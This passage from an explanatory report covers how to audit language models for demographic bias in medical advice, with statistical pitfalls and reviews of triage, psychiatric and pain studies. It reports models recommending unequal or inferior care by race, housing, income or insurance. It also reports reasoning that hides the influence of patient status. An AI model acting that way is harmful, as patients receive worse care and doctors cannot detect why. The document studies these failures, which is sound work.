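If the model admits men in 30% of runs and women in 40%, two runs of the same prompt are expected to disagree 42% of the time for men and 48% for women, so the average floor is 45%. When the two runs differ in the patient's sex, the expected flip rate is 46%. The ten-point gap in admissions means one extra admission for every ten women, but it raises the flip rate only one point above the floor.

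To detect that one-point difference four times out of five with a test at the usual 5% level, an auditor would need nearly 39,000 pairs to measure the flip rate and as many again to measure the floor. Comparing the admission rates directly, 30% against 40%, takes only about 350 independent answers about each sex.

A flip rate at or below the floor doesn't show that a model is fair, because the rate can be below the floor even when the model treats the groups differently. Suppose the model admits men in 60% of runs and women in 70%, and the auditor measures the floor only for men. The floor is then 48%, but the expected flip rate is 46%.

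### Which patients gain and which lose

The flip rate also doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Suppose an auditor runs 200 cases, each once with a man and once with a woman, and a model's decision on admission differs in 40 of them. The flip rate is 20% whether the model admits only the man in 20 of those 40 cases and only the woman in the other 20, or only the man in 30 and only the woman in 10. But in the second example, the model admits men more often, by ten percentage points.

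McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, uses only the pairs that differ. If the patient's sex has no effect on the model, each of these pairs is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Forty tosses of a fair coin produce a split of 30 to 10, or a more uneven one, only about 0.2% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the second result. It explains a 20–20 split perfectly well. (This exact version of the test is rather cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a slightly adjusted one called mid-*p*.)

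McNemar's test needs only one answer to each version of a case, but it needs many cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which the patient's group raised the probability of a yes by ten percentage points in every case. The test detected the difference in 15% of the simulated audits with 50 cases, 44% of those with 100 and 94% of those with 300.

The test can also miss effects that cancel out. A model might admit women more often than men for chest pain and less often for stomach pain. When the researchers simulated ten-point effects that ran one way in half the cases and the other way in the rest, the test detected a difference in only 5% of audits, even with 300 cases. To find such a pattern, an auditor has to run both versions of each case many times, or test each kind of case separately.

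### Repeated runs are not new patients

Running a case ten times gives a better estimate of what the model does with that case, but it reveals nothing about other patients. Statisticians call it pseudoreplication when a researcher counts the repeats as separate patients. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a formula from survey research for the damage this does:

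design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of runs per case, and *ρ* measures how alike the runs of one case are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different cases) to 1 (identical). If an auditor runs sixteen cases ten times each and *ρ* is 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2. The 160 answers then give about as much information on the model's overall admission rate as roughly 20 independent answers would (160 / 8.2). Treating all 160 as independent would understate the margin of error by a factor of almost three.

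One remedy, described in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), is to average the repeated runs and analyse the averages. Comparing the two versions of each case also helps, because it removes differences between cases. But the number of cases still limits what an audit can show, as it did in the bipolar depression study by Perlis and colleagues.

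### Can an auditor remove the inconsistency?

An auditor could ask a model the same question five times and use the majority answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by splitting each set of ten runs into two groups of five and checking whether the two majorities differed. Voting lowered Claude Haiku's floor by 39% (95% confidence interval 18% to 64%), from 8.7% to 5.3%. In the four small models they ran on their own computer, the reduction ranged from 8% to 47%.

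Taking a majority vote over repeated runs works well only when the model already leans strongly one way. If it says yes in 10% of runs, two runs on the same prompt disagree 18% of the time, while two five-run votes disagree less than 2% of the time. If it says yes in 40% of runs, voting only reduces disagreement from 48% to 43%.

Voting also distorts the gap the auditor is trying to measure. Admission rates of 30% and 40% become about 16% and 32% after a majority vote of five runs, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. Rates of 10% and 15% become about 1% and 3%, so a 5-point gap shrinks to 2. A patient who asks a chatbot once gets one answer, so the single-run gap is what matters to that patient.

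Setting the temperature to zero removes more of the inconsistency. It brought the floor to zero in three of the four small models and from 23.8% to 2.7% in the fourth. gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers used through a commercial service, still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. But at a temperature of zero, a description that moves the probability of admission from 49% to 51% can change the answer every time, while one that moves it from 10% to 40% may not change it at all. An audit should therefore use the same settings that doctors and patients get.

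### Showing that two groups get the same advice

Because a non-significant difference may only mean that the audit was too small, as in the ChatGPT depression study, a claim of equal treatment needs an equivalence test. Its margin should be the largest gap that would be acceptable. The usual method runs two tests, one to rule out a gap beyond the margin in one direction and one for the other direction. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of five percentage points:

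| Measured gap | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −9 to 11 | Too uncertain to judge |
| 1 point | −2 to 4 | Equivalent |
| 3 points | 2 to 4 | A real gap, but within the margin |

Xia used an equivalence test to find out whether a patient's writing style changes a model's diagnosis. Accuracy counted as equivalent if it differed by less than three percentage points, and every difference measured in the five strongest models was smaller than that. But for five combinations of model and writing style, the confidence interval extended past this margin by up to 1.8 points. The study therefore did not show equivalence on accuracy for those five, even though its title makes a general claim.

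The margin should depend on what would matter to patients. Xia set the margin for a second measure, the overlap in wording between two answers, at about three times the width of a confidence interval. That width depends on the number of cases in the study, so it doesn't indicate how large a difference would be harmful.

### When an audit makes many comparisons

Audits usually compare many combinations of groups, decisions and models, so some differences will look significant by chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) made 1,386 comparisons, enough to produce up to about 69 false positives at the 5% significance level.

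Two corrections are common. Holm's method limits the risk of even one false alarm. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. It multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and divides by its rank. (If an adjusted value comes out of order, both methods bring it into line with its neighbours.) Here is what they do to four p-values:

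| Original | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

At the 5% level, one difference remains significant after the Holm correction and three after Benjamini–Hochberg. Both methods work only if the researcher includes every comparison. If a researcher tests forty differences but corrects only for the five that look interesting, the correction does little to prevent false positives.

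### Labels, names and other cues

An auditor can state a patient's group with an identity label ("a Black woman") or imply it with a name, and the choice can reverse the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for advice on health, salaries or the law. In the health questions, users described symptoms and asked whether to seek care. The researchers signalled race with a label, a first name, African American dialect, or earlier conversations with a real user of that race.

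In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, one favouring Black users and the other white users. A single cue disagreed with the majority of cues on the direction of bias 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender. Many of the gaps were small, but with up to a million prompts per cue and topic, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The largest gaps from dialect were in OLMo 2, where outcomes for Black users differed from those for white users by 4% to 8%.

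One reason for the disagreement is that models often don't connect a cue with a group. Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess users' race from cues meant to suggest they were Black. It answered "Black" for 99% of the labels, 9% to 36% of the names (depending on the name list), 10% of the dialect prompts and under 2% of the conversations. So if a model gives the same advice to Tyrone and Greg, it may not have linked either name to a race.

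The cues also carry other information. Dialect changes the wording of the question. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user writing in dialect was Black, yet its answers to dialect prompts still differed, so it was probably responding to the language. Names can suggest social class as well as race, and *AgentFairBench* (2026) warns that Hispanic names can also suggest immigrant status. Income cues have the same problem. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), all three models changed how urgently they treated identical symptoms when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status, but only Gemini Flash reliably did so when the prompt gave a ZIP code instead.

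Labels are clearer, but real patients rarely use them to describe themselves, and developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race or sex. A model could therefore pass an audit that uses labels and still treat patients differently because of their names or how they write.

An audit that uses names to signal group needs several names for each group, because a model may respond to one particular name. Young and Matthews, for instance, found a small apparent gap between white men and everyone else, but traced it mostly to Greg Baker, one of their two white male names.

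### An audit that tested its own method

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) specified their main test before collecting any data. They presented twelve job applicants, twelve loan applicants and twelve emergency patients under 40 names each, five for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction.

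Ratings for emergency patients with Black names and those with white names were nearly identical, differing by 0.003 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.015 to 0.021). The rankings were less precise and could have missed a gap smaller than about a quarter of a position. The cases came from *AgentFairBench*, which advises giving its emergency results less weight than its others because a yes-or-no decision is a poor model of triage, where staff decide who goes first.

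The researchers also planted biases of known size in the emergency rankings to see whether their method would find them. The method estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48. It estimated a planted gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but that estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The audit could therefore detect large biases in the rankings, but not small ones.

In the audit, candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher, an effect at least as large as most of the differences between groups. When the four candidates in a ranking were identical except for their names, the models always declared a tie, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness 89% of the time. Both responses were just as common when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the models may have declared ties simply because the applications were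 otherwise identical. Vohra and Ravikiran based their conclusions about ranking on cases where the candidates also differed in quality, which the models described as fairness tests only 2% of the time.

The researchers also nearly reported a bias that didn't exist. In a check on the wording of the instructions, applicants with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower, but a mistake in assigning the names had given them weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference fell to 0.01 points.

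### A checklist for reading an audit

- Count the different cases, not the answers. Fifty cases run twenty times each are still fifty cases.
- Check that only the patient's group changes between versions, and look for a control with an irrelevant detail such as eye colour.
- Look for the instability floor of each decision, measured for both versions and at the settings that users get.
- Find out which group gained and which lost. A flip rate alone can't show this.
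- If the audit reports no bias, look for an equivalence test and ask whether its margin is small enough to protect patients.
- Count all the comparisons, including those that found nothing, and check that the correction covers them.
- See how the audit signalled the patient's group, and whether it used more than one kind of cue and several names per group.
- Check whether the researchers planted a known bias, and how small a bias their method could detect.

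## Do models recommend different care to different groups of patients?

Models often recommend different care to different groups, but the size of the difference depends on the decision. In the largest audit, the patient's stated group strongly affected whether models recommended a mental health assessment, but only slightly affected how urgent they judged the case to be. Other audits found differences in the opposite direction, or none.

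Early tests found less bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zack and colleagues found sex and racial bias in the patients GPT-4 invented for teaching, but no significant racial bias in its referrals and no group that consistently got worse lists of possible diagnoses. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test with 45 vignettes in which demographic information made no difference to how well a model judged urgency. The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with French doctors also found no significant bias, but it could reliably detect only very large gaps.

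### Nine models and 1,000 emergency cases

The largest audit appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), a press release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group where most of the team worked.

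The models answered four multiple-choice questions about each patient: how urgent the case was, what further tests to run, where to treat the patient, and whether a mental health assessment was needed. The researchers compared the answers with doctors' judgement and with each model's own answers to a version of the case that left out the patient's background. Models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that, for some LGBTQIA+ groups, models recommended the assessment six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated.

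Models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to recommend no further testing for low-income patients. The main differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

An earlier version of the work, the preprint *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), gives effect sizes for each question. It used 500 cases, 23 patient groups and 432,000 answers. Two questions had yes-or-no answers. The other two had four options, which the researchers scored as steps from least to most care. Testing ranged from none to advanced imaging, and treatment ranged from outpatient care to intensive care.

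| Question | Models with significant differences | Largest example given |
|---|---|---|
| Is the case urgent? | 2 of 9 | Homeless patients: 6 points more often (Gemma 2 9B) |
| What further tests? | 4 of 9 | High-income patients: 0.22 steps more (Qwen2 72B) |
| Where to treat? | 7 of 9 | Homeless patients: 0.23 steps more (Phi-3.5 mini) |
| Mental health assessment? | 9 of 9 | Homeless patients: 84 points more often (GPT-4o) |

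Omar and colleagues describe the last result as a 73.3% increase, which makes it sound smaller than it is. Their percentages only work if "no" counts as 1 and "yes" as 2, so that an average score rising from 1.15 to 1.99 is an increase of 73%. Read that way, GPT-4o recommended an assessment for about 15% of the patients without a label and 99% of the homeless ones. (The preprint's figures for transgender men don't fit this coding, so there is probably an error in at least one of the printed numbers.)

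The differences in urgency were much smaller. With all nine models combined, Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients were rated "urgent" 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more often than unlabelled patients, or about one extra urgent rating for every 60 patients. The preprint used a 5% significance threshold without correcting for multiple comparisons. With 23 groups, nine models and four questions, there were 828 possible comparisons, enough to produce about 41 false positives by chance. The small effects in single models therefore deserve little weight, though a gap of 84 points would survive any correction.

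### What a comparison with an unlabelled patient can show

Most of these audits compare a labelled patient with an unlabelled one. A gap between the two shows that adding the label changed the answer, but not which patient got the right care, because there is usually no guideline or expert answer to check against. The published Mount Sinai audit is better than most in this respect because it also had the doctors' baseline.

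It doesn't show that one group fares worse than another, either. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, asked open models to rate the urgency of 352 real children's emergency visits on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They ran each case without any background and then with one added line, such as the child's race or housing. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model:

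| Added line | Rating changed | To less urgent | To more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Black | 19.0% | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Stable housing | 18.8% | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Homeless or unstable housing | 18.2% | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Adding the label "Black" changed one rating in five, and adding "White" changed nearly as many. In both cases, the changes went almost equally in each direction. An auditor who tested only "Black" might call this racial bias because they wouldn't see that "White" had a similar effect. The two housing labels also changed the same share of ratings as each other, but one made children look less urgent and the other made them look more urgent, a difference that comparing only the shares would miss. The model ran without random sampling and gave identical answers in five repeated runs, so inconsistency between runs can't explain these changes.

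A patient whose group isn't stated is not a neutral baseline, because a model may fill in the missing details from the kind of patient most common in its training text. Comparing recommendations for patients with two different group labels is more useful for judging fairness between groups.

### Newer models and other illnesses

In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), the Mount Sinai researchers asked GPT-5 the same four questions, using 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4o, and on several measures it seemed worse. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, whatever was wrong with the patient, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

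*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* describes a 2026 test of OpenEvidence, a chatbot that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. The researchers used 100 cases and 20 labels. OpenEvidence was consistent across groups on urgency, tests and treatment, but not on mental health screening:

| Patient | Screening recommended |
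|---|---|
| No label | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Homeless | 78–87% |

The researchers also examined 193 of the chatbot's written explanations and concluded that the difference was in their structure and tone rather than in the recommendation itself. That conclusion seems inconsistent with the rates in the table.

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found some differences in the opposite direction. The study gave twelve models 100 invented cases of dizziness, unlabelled and with 33 different labels, ten times each. Compared with unlabelled patients, the models recommended mental health referral 7.7 percentage points less often for homeless patients and 12.2 points less often for Black transgender women. They recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients,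 which also contradicts the earlier audit. Two of the Mount Sinai researchers worked on both studies and the methods were similar, so the reversal probably comes from the illness, the models or the wording of the questions.

One possible reason is that anxiety is a common cause of dizziness, so a mental health referral depends partly on what seems to be causing the symptom. A model that rates a physical cause as more likely in poorer patients would recommend more scans and fewer mental health referrals for them. The abstract doesn't report a test of this explanation, and it may be wrong.

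Tessler and colleagues found that differences were largest when the diagnosis was unclear and shrank when the case included clearer diagnostic information. This fits the other audits. Vital signs and symptoms largely determine how urgent a case is, but the patient's label can easily influence the answer when a model is asked whether an assessment is "indicated" and given no criteria.

Exam questions leave even less room for differences between groups, because each has one right answer. In *FairMedQA* (2025), a benchmark that varies the patient's demographics in each medical question, GPT-5's accuracy differed by 3 percentage points between groups, while the worst model's differed by more than 19 points. The gap was 8 points smaller for GPT-5 mini than for GPT-4.1 mini. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* reports no significant difference when researchers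 changed the patient's gender or ethnicity, with accuracy staying around 69% to 71%. GPT-5 can therefore have fairly similar accuracy across groups on exam questions and still recommend mental health screening for every patient with a certain label.

### Psychiatric treatment plans

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical model built on Llama 3, on ten cases covering five psychiatric diagnoses. Each case came in three versions. One left out the patient's race, one implied it with a name common among Black Americans, and one used the same name and stated that the patient was African American. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the 120 answers and scored them for bias.

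The diagnoses barely changed. The treatment plans changed more, and the researchers judged that models often proposed inferior treatment when the case stated or implied the patient's race. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* gives examples:

- ChatGPT and NewMes-15 left out medication for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) when the case stated that the patient was Black, but recommended it when the case didn't mention race.
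- Claude suggested guardianship, in which someone else takes legal decisions for the patient, for depression cases only when the case stated the patient's race.
- Gemini put more emphasis on cutting down alcohol in anxiety cases, again only when the case stated the patient's race.

These differences are worrying because a suggestion of guardianship could harm a patient much more than an unnecessary screening questionnaire would. But the 120 answers cover ten cases, four models and three versions, so each model answered each version of a case only once. A model that mentions guardianship in one run out of five would produce the same pattern fairly often by chance. No version described the patient as white either, so the comparison has the weakness of any unlabelled baseline.

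Treatment recommendations changed more than diagnoses, perhaps partly because of the form of the answers. A diagnosis is usually one or two words that the symptoms determine, while a treatment plan lists drugs, therapies and advice, any of which can drop out between runs. NewMes-15 had the highest bias scores and Gemini the lowest.

### Income and insurance in Chinese models

Liu and colleagues took 19 teaching cases and varied the patient's sex, ethnicity (Han or minority), education (primary school or university), income and health insurance, which gave 32 versions of each case. They compared these versions with each other instead of with a version that left these details out. They ran each version 25 times on three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and collected 45,600 answers.

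The clearest difference was in referrals. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another health facility 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though it came mainly from Qwen. The models also recommended referral 1.1 points more often for minority patients than for Han patients, and 0.8 points more often for low-income patients than for high-income ones. With only 19 cases, gaps that small are weak evidence about other patients.

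Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4 tended to refer patients to specialists or larger hospitals, while the Chinese models were more likely to move uninsured patients elsewhere. A referral can be good care if it leads to a specialist, but they interpret referrals of uninsured patients as possible refusals to treat, because hospitals in China risk not being paid by these patients.

The models did not order CT, MRI or ultrasound scans significantly more often for any group, including richer patients. The five facts also affected diagnosis, but in no consistent direction. In 11 of the 19 cases, at least one of the facts affected how high the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis. In the most extreme example, a patient having a panic attack, Qwen listed the right diagnosis among its top three for 98% of the patients with a primary-school education and 31% of those with a degree.

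### Emergency triage by sex and race

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on the cases of real emergency patients, using the same five-level urgency scale as Aljohani and colleagues. They wrote twelve versions of each case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and analysed 2,280 versions, covering 190 patients. Every version specified a sex and racial group, so the study could compare groups only with each other, not with a version that left those details out.

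The largest gap was in GPT-4o mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men 3.05 for identical symptoms. A lower level means that staff see the patient sooner. Differences by race were also significant in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and two Claude 3 models. These differences were the opposite of the usual pattern in hospitals, and Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training after the models' initial training may have overcorrected.

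The article's results are more mixed than its description of bias as "rampant across all models". Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini had no significant differences by sex, race or the two together. White men's averages were last, or tied for last, in only three of the seven models, although the article calls them the least favoured group in every model.

Other triage audits also found mixed results. In a survey of earlier work, Young and Matthews cite an audit in which five commercial models changed 9.9% to 43.8% of their answers when researchers swapped the patient's gender. In another audit they cite, researchers judged the changes by what later happened to real patients, and found harmful changes in priority because of homelessness, psychiatric history, frequent visits, age and substance use, but not because of race, language or insurance. Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models and found that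 patients' names had no significant effect on emergency ratings.

### Which way do the differences run?

Some models recommend more care for marginalised patients, while others recommend fewer tests for poorer patients. An average "bias score" that ignores direction, such as the one Omar and colleagues calculated for their preprint, combines both kinds of difference into one number.

| Patients | Difference | Audit |
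|---|---|---|
| Homeless | More mental health assessments, more intensive treatment | Omar and colleagues |
| Homeless | More mental health screening, no difference in treatment | OpenEvidence test |
| Homeless | Fewer mental health referrals for dizziness | Tessler and colleagues |
| Low income | Less testing | Omar and colleagues |
| Low income | More brain scans for dizziness | Tessler and colleagues |
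| Low socioeconomic status | More urgent care | *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* |
| Uninsured | More referrals elsewhere, no difference in scans | Liu and colleagues |
| Native Hawaiian women | Seen sooner than white men (GPT-4o mini) | Lee and colleagues |

More care isn't always better. An unnecessary admission exposes a patient to hospital infections and may bring a large bill. If a patient with stomach pain gets a mental health referral, doctors may take the pain less seriously. Less testing can spare a patient a pointless scan, but it can also leave a brain bleed undetected. Without a standard for each case, researchers can report which group got more care but not which group was better off.

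### Could the differences reflect real need?

People often respond to these audits that doctors also treat patients differently, sometimes for good reason. Whether this is a good response depends on the particular difference in treatment.

Different recommendations are easiest to defend for homelessness and hospital admission, where a small shift from outpatient care towards a ward is defensible if the patient has nowhere to recover. A shift from a ward to intensive care would not be, because the need for intensive care depends on how ill the patient is. The preprint's four-step score can't distinguish between these two shifts.

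Differences in mental health assessment are harder to judge. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, and screening costs little, so a somewhat higher rate would be reasonable. But a rise from 15% to 99% means that GPT-4o recommended an assessment for almost every homeless patient, regardless of the complaint. The dizziness audit is further evidence that need doesn't explain the difference. Homeless people with dizziness still have a higher average need for mental health care, but the models referred them less often than unlabelled patients.

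There is no medical reason to give a richer patient an MRI scan and a poorer patient with the same symptoms no tests. The most likely defence is that the poorer patient may not be able to pay. A doctor can discuss the cost with the patient, but if a model omits the scan without saying so, the patient doesn't get to decide. The same problem arises when a model sends an uninsured patient elsewhere.

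*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* found that all three models rated the same symptoms as more urgent in poorer patients. It attributes this to an apparent assumption that these patients would struggle to get care later. Such caution could save someone who has no family doctor, but the cases didn't state that the patients lacked one. Some patients on low incomes can see their doctor the next day, and a model could ask whether that is the case.

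None of this helps to explain the psychiatric examples. Being Black is not a reason to omit ADHD medication or to propose guardianship.

Aljohani and colleagues decided in advance to count changes due to race, language, insurance, income or housing as potential bias. They separately analysed facts that can indicate how ill a child is, such as a recent hospital stay or a warning call from an ambulance crew. For children with safety concerns at home, Qwen2.5-7B raised the urgency in 33% of cases. Clinicians would have to review those cases to decide whether this was prejudice or sensible caution.

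Models can also ignore a patient's group when it should matter. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* describes a patient who had sex with men and women without condoms. When researchers asked the models an explicit question or gave them a clinical note, none suggested doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some sexually transmitted infections in such patients. One answer recommended freezing sperm for a transgender man, who doesn't produce sperm. The models also did poorly on guidelines when the case didn't mention the patient's identity, so part of the problem was poor medical knowledge.

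### Telling a model to ignore who the patient is

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary of the Mount Sinai audit, prompting reduced GPT-4o's bias in 67% of cases.

Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested six models that were among the best available in December 2025. Unlike most audits, theirs scored the answers against guidelines. In the treatment case, a patient with epilepsy has had a seizure in the past year despite taking medication, and the right answer is to adjust the medication. The patient is a male investment banker from New York with a gold watch in one version and an unemployed woman from Panama in dirty, torn clothes in the other. The researchers then added a sentence telling the model to consider the case with all irrelevant facts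 removed. They ran each version ten times per model.

| Model | Correct without the instruction (banker / unemployed woman) | Correct with it (banker / unemployed woman) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% / 0% | 80% / 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 20% | 70% / 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 70% | 100% / 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 10% / 30% | 30% / 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% / 10% | 20% / 0% |
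| Average | 63% / 38% | 67% / 58% |

With the instruction, the average gap fell from 25 points to 8 and the models gave more correct answers overall, but results differed considerably between models. The gap closed for GPT-5.2 and nearly closed for Gemini. Claude Sonnet's gap shrank partly because it gave the banker worse advice. Grok and Kimi, which had slightly favoured the woman, now favoured the banker.

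In a second case, about diagnosis, the gap fell from 45 to 27 points. Gemini's accuracy for the poorer patient rose from 0% to 100%, while Claude Sonnet's fell from 30% to 0%.

This result is dramatic, but the test was very small, with one case for treatment and one for diagnosis. The two versions differed in sex, origin, job and clothing, so it's impossible to tell which of these mattered. A patient's sex can affect which epilepsy drug a doctor might add, as with valproate, but it doesn't affect whether the current treatment is working.

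Other tests give less reason to think that instructions reduce bias. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, the differences persisted when the models were told directly to avoid bias, and the models' stated reasoning mostly didn't mention the patient's status. A doctor who read that reasoning would have had little chance of spotting the influence. Aljohani and colleagues told every model to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and other listed facts, but Qwen2.5-7B still changed its rating in 16% of comparisons. They never ran the models without the instruction, so it is unclear how much it helped.

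Asking a model to reason step by step before answering may also reduce these differences. When Lee and colleagues did this, the gap between Native Hawaiian women and white men in GPT-4o mini fell from 0.66 of a level to 0.23, but differences by race remained significant in both that model and GPT-4o.

### Training the difference away

Developers can also change the model itself, for example through preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same question to make the model more likely to give the better one. To reduce bias, the better answer would be the one that doesn't change with the patient's group. Young and Matthews note that Poulain and colleagues proposed this kind of training after testing eight models on medical questions. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes prompting and debiasing methods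 as promising but calls for validated methods before hospitals use the models.

Aljohani and colleagues tried a different method, further training on the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 written cases with the urgency levels that nurses had assigned. The training didn't specifically address fairness, but the share of ratings that changed when the researchers added a line about the patient's background fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. Using a larger medical model didn't have the same effect. Google's MedGemma 27B, which is almost four times the size, changed its rating in 41% of comparisons.

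A model could get a low rate by ignoring everything added to a case, so the researchers also added facts that should matter. Although training had made the model less sensitive to background, it responded to illness more often than the original did. When the researchers wrote that the child was having a seizure on arrival, the trained model raised the urgency in 100% of cases, compared with 86% for the original.

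Some differences remained after training. The model lowered the urgency in 7.7% of cases for children with commercial insurance and 4.0% for uninsured children. It also lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases when the child arrived during a busy night or weekend, although crowding doesn't make a child less ill. The training labels came from nurses, and Aljohani and colleagues cite evidence that triage by hospital staff differs by race, language and insurance. A model that closely matches the nurses' labels could therefore also learn their biases.

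The researchers repeated the audit on 245 cases in the style of the triage handbook, and the trained model kept its original rating in about 96% of comparisons. The training data also included 245 handbook-style cases. If these are the same cases, the model was trained on the answers, and the result would be weaker evidence than it looks.

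## Do models repeat doctors' unequal treatment of pain?

In the United States, Black patients in pain are less likely than white patients to get opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone. In a 2021 test, GPT-3 showed a weak version of the same pattern, but newer models mostly don't. When their advice differs by race, they tend to recommend slightly more pain relief for Black patients. The clearest differences in their advice involve patients' housing and income.

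### How unequally do doctors treat pain?

*Racial Disparities in Opioid Prescribing in the United States* (Hirani, Benkli and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of earlier studies. The odds of getting an opioid were 17% lower for Black patients than for white patients, and 20% lower for Hispanic patients. If half of white patients got an opioid, about 45% of Black patients and 44% of Hispanic patients would get one. For painkillers of any kind, the gaps were somewhat smaller and not statistically significant. None of the studies covered prescriptions after 2016.

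A study of more than 200,000 emergency visits for pain between 1999 and 2020 found that Black patients were 25% more likely than white patients to get only non-opioid painkillers such as ibuprofen (Fortune, 2023), although the type and severity of pain did not differ significantly by race. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for insurance, age and region.

Fewer opioids can also mean better care, since doctors have prescribed too many of them. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations, and false beliefs*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) think the racial gap in pain treatment probably reflects both too much medication for white patients and too little for Black patients. They cite a study in which 35% of cancer patients from racial minorities received the prescriptions that World Health Organization guidelines recommend, compared with 50% of other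 cancer patients.

Doctors may treat pain unequally because they know little about a patient and fall back on assumptions about the patient's group. Researchers at Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, tested this explanation by showing emergency clinicians each patient's treatment preference and risk of misusing opioids. Black patients were still less likely to get an opioid prescription. However, the gap may have closed for some injuries. *Equity in the Early Pain Management of Long Bone Fractures*, which used records from 57 US healthcare organisations, concludes that it has closed in the early treatment of long bone fractures.

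Women also get less pain relief in some emergency departments. *The Importance of Gender-Sensitive Health Care in the Context of Pain* describes a study of 981 patients with abdominal pain, in which 60% of women and 67% of men got pain medication, although their pain scores were similar. Young and Matthews report that 45% of the women and 56% of the men got opioids.

Women can also wait longer for pain medication. In *Retrospective Analysis of Disparities in Timing of Prehospital and Emergency Department Pain Management*, the median wait was 76 minutes for women and 57 for men. After adjustment for urgency, pain score and other factors, women waited 13% longer, but the difference was not significant among younger adults. The evidence on sex is less consistent than that on race. *The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia* notes that some emergency departments showed no difference, or gave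 women painkillers more often.

### What medical trainees believed

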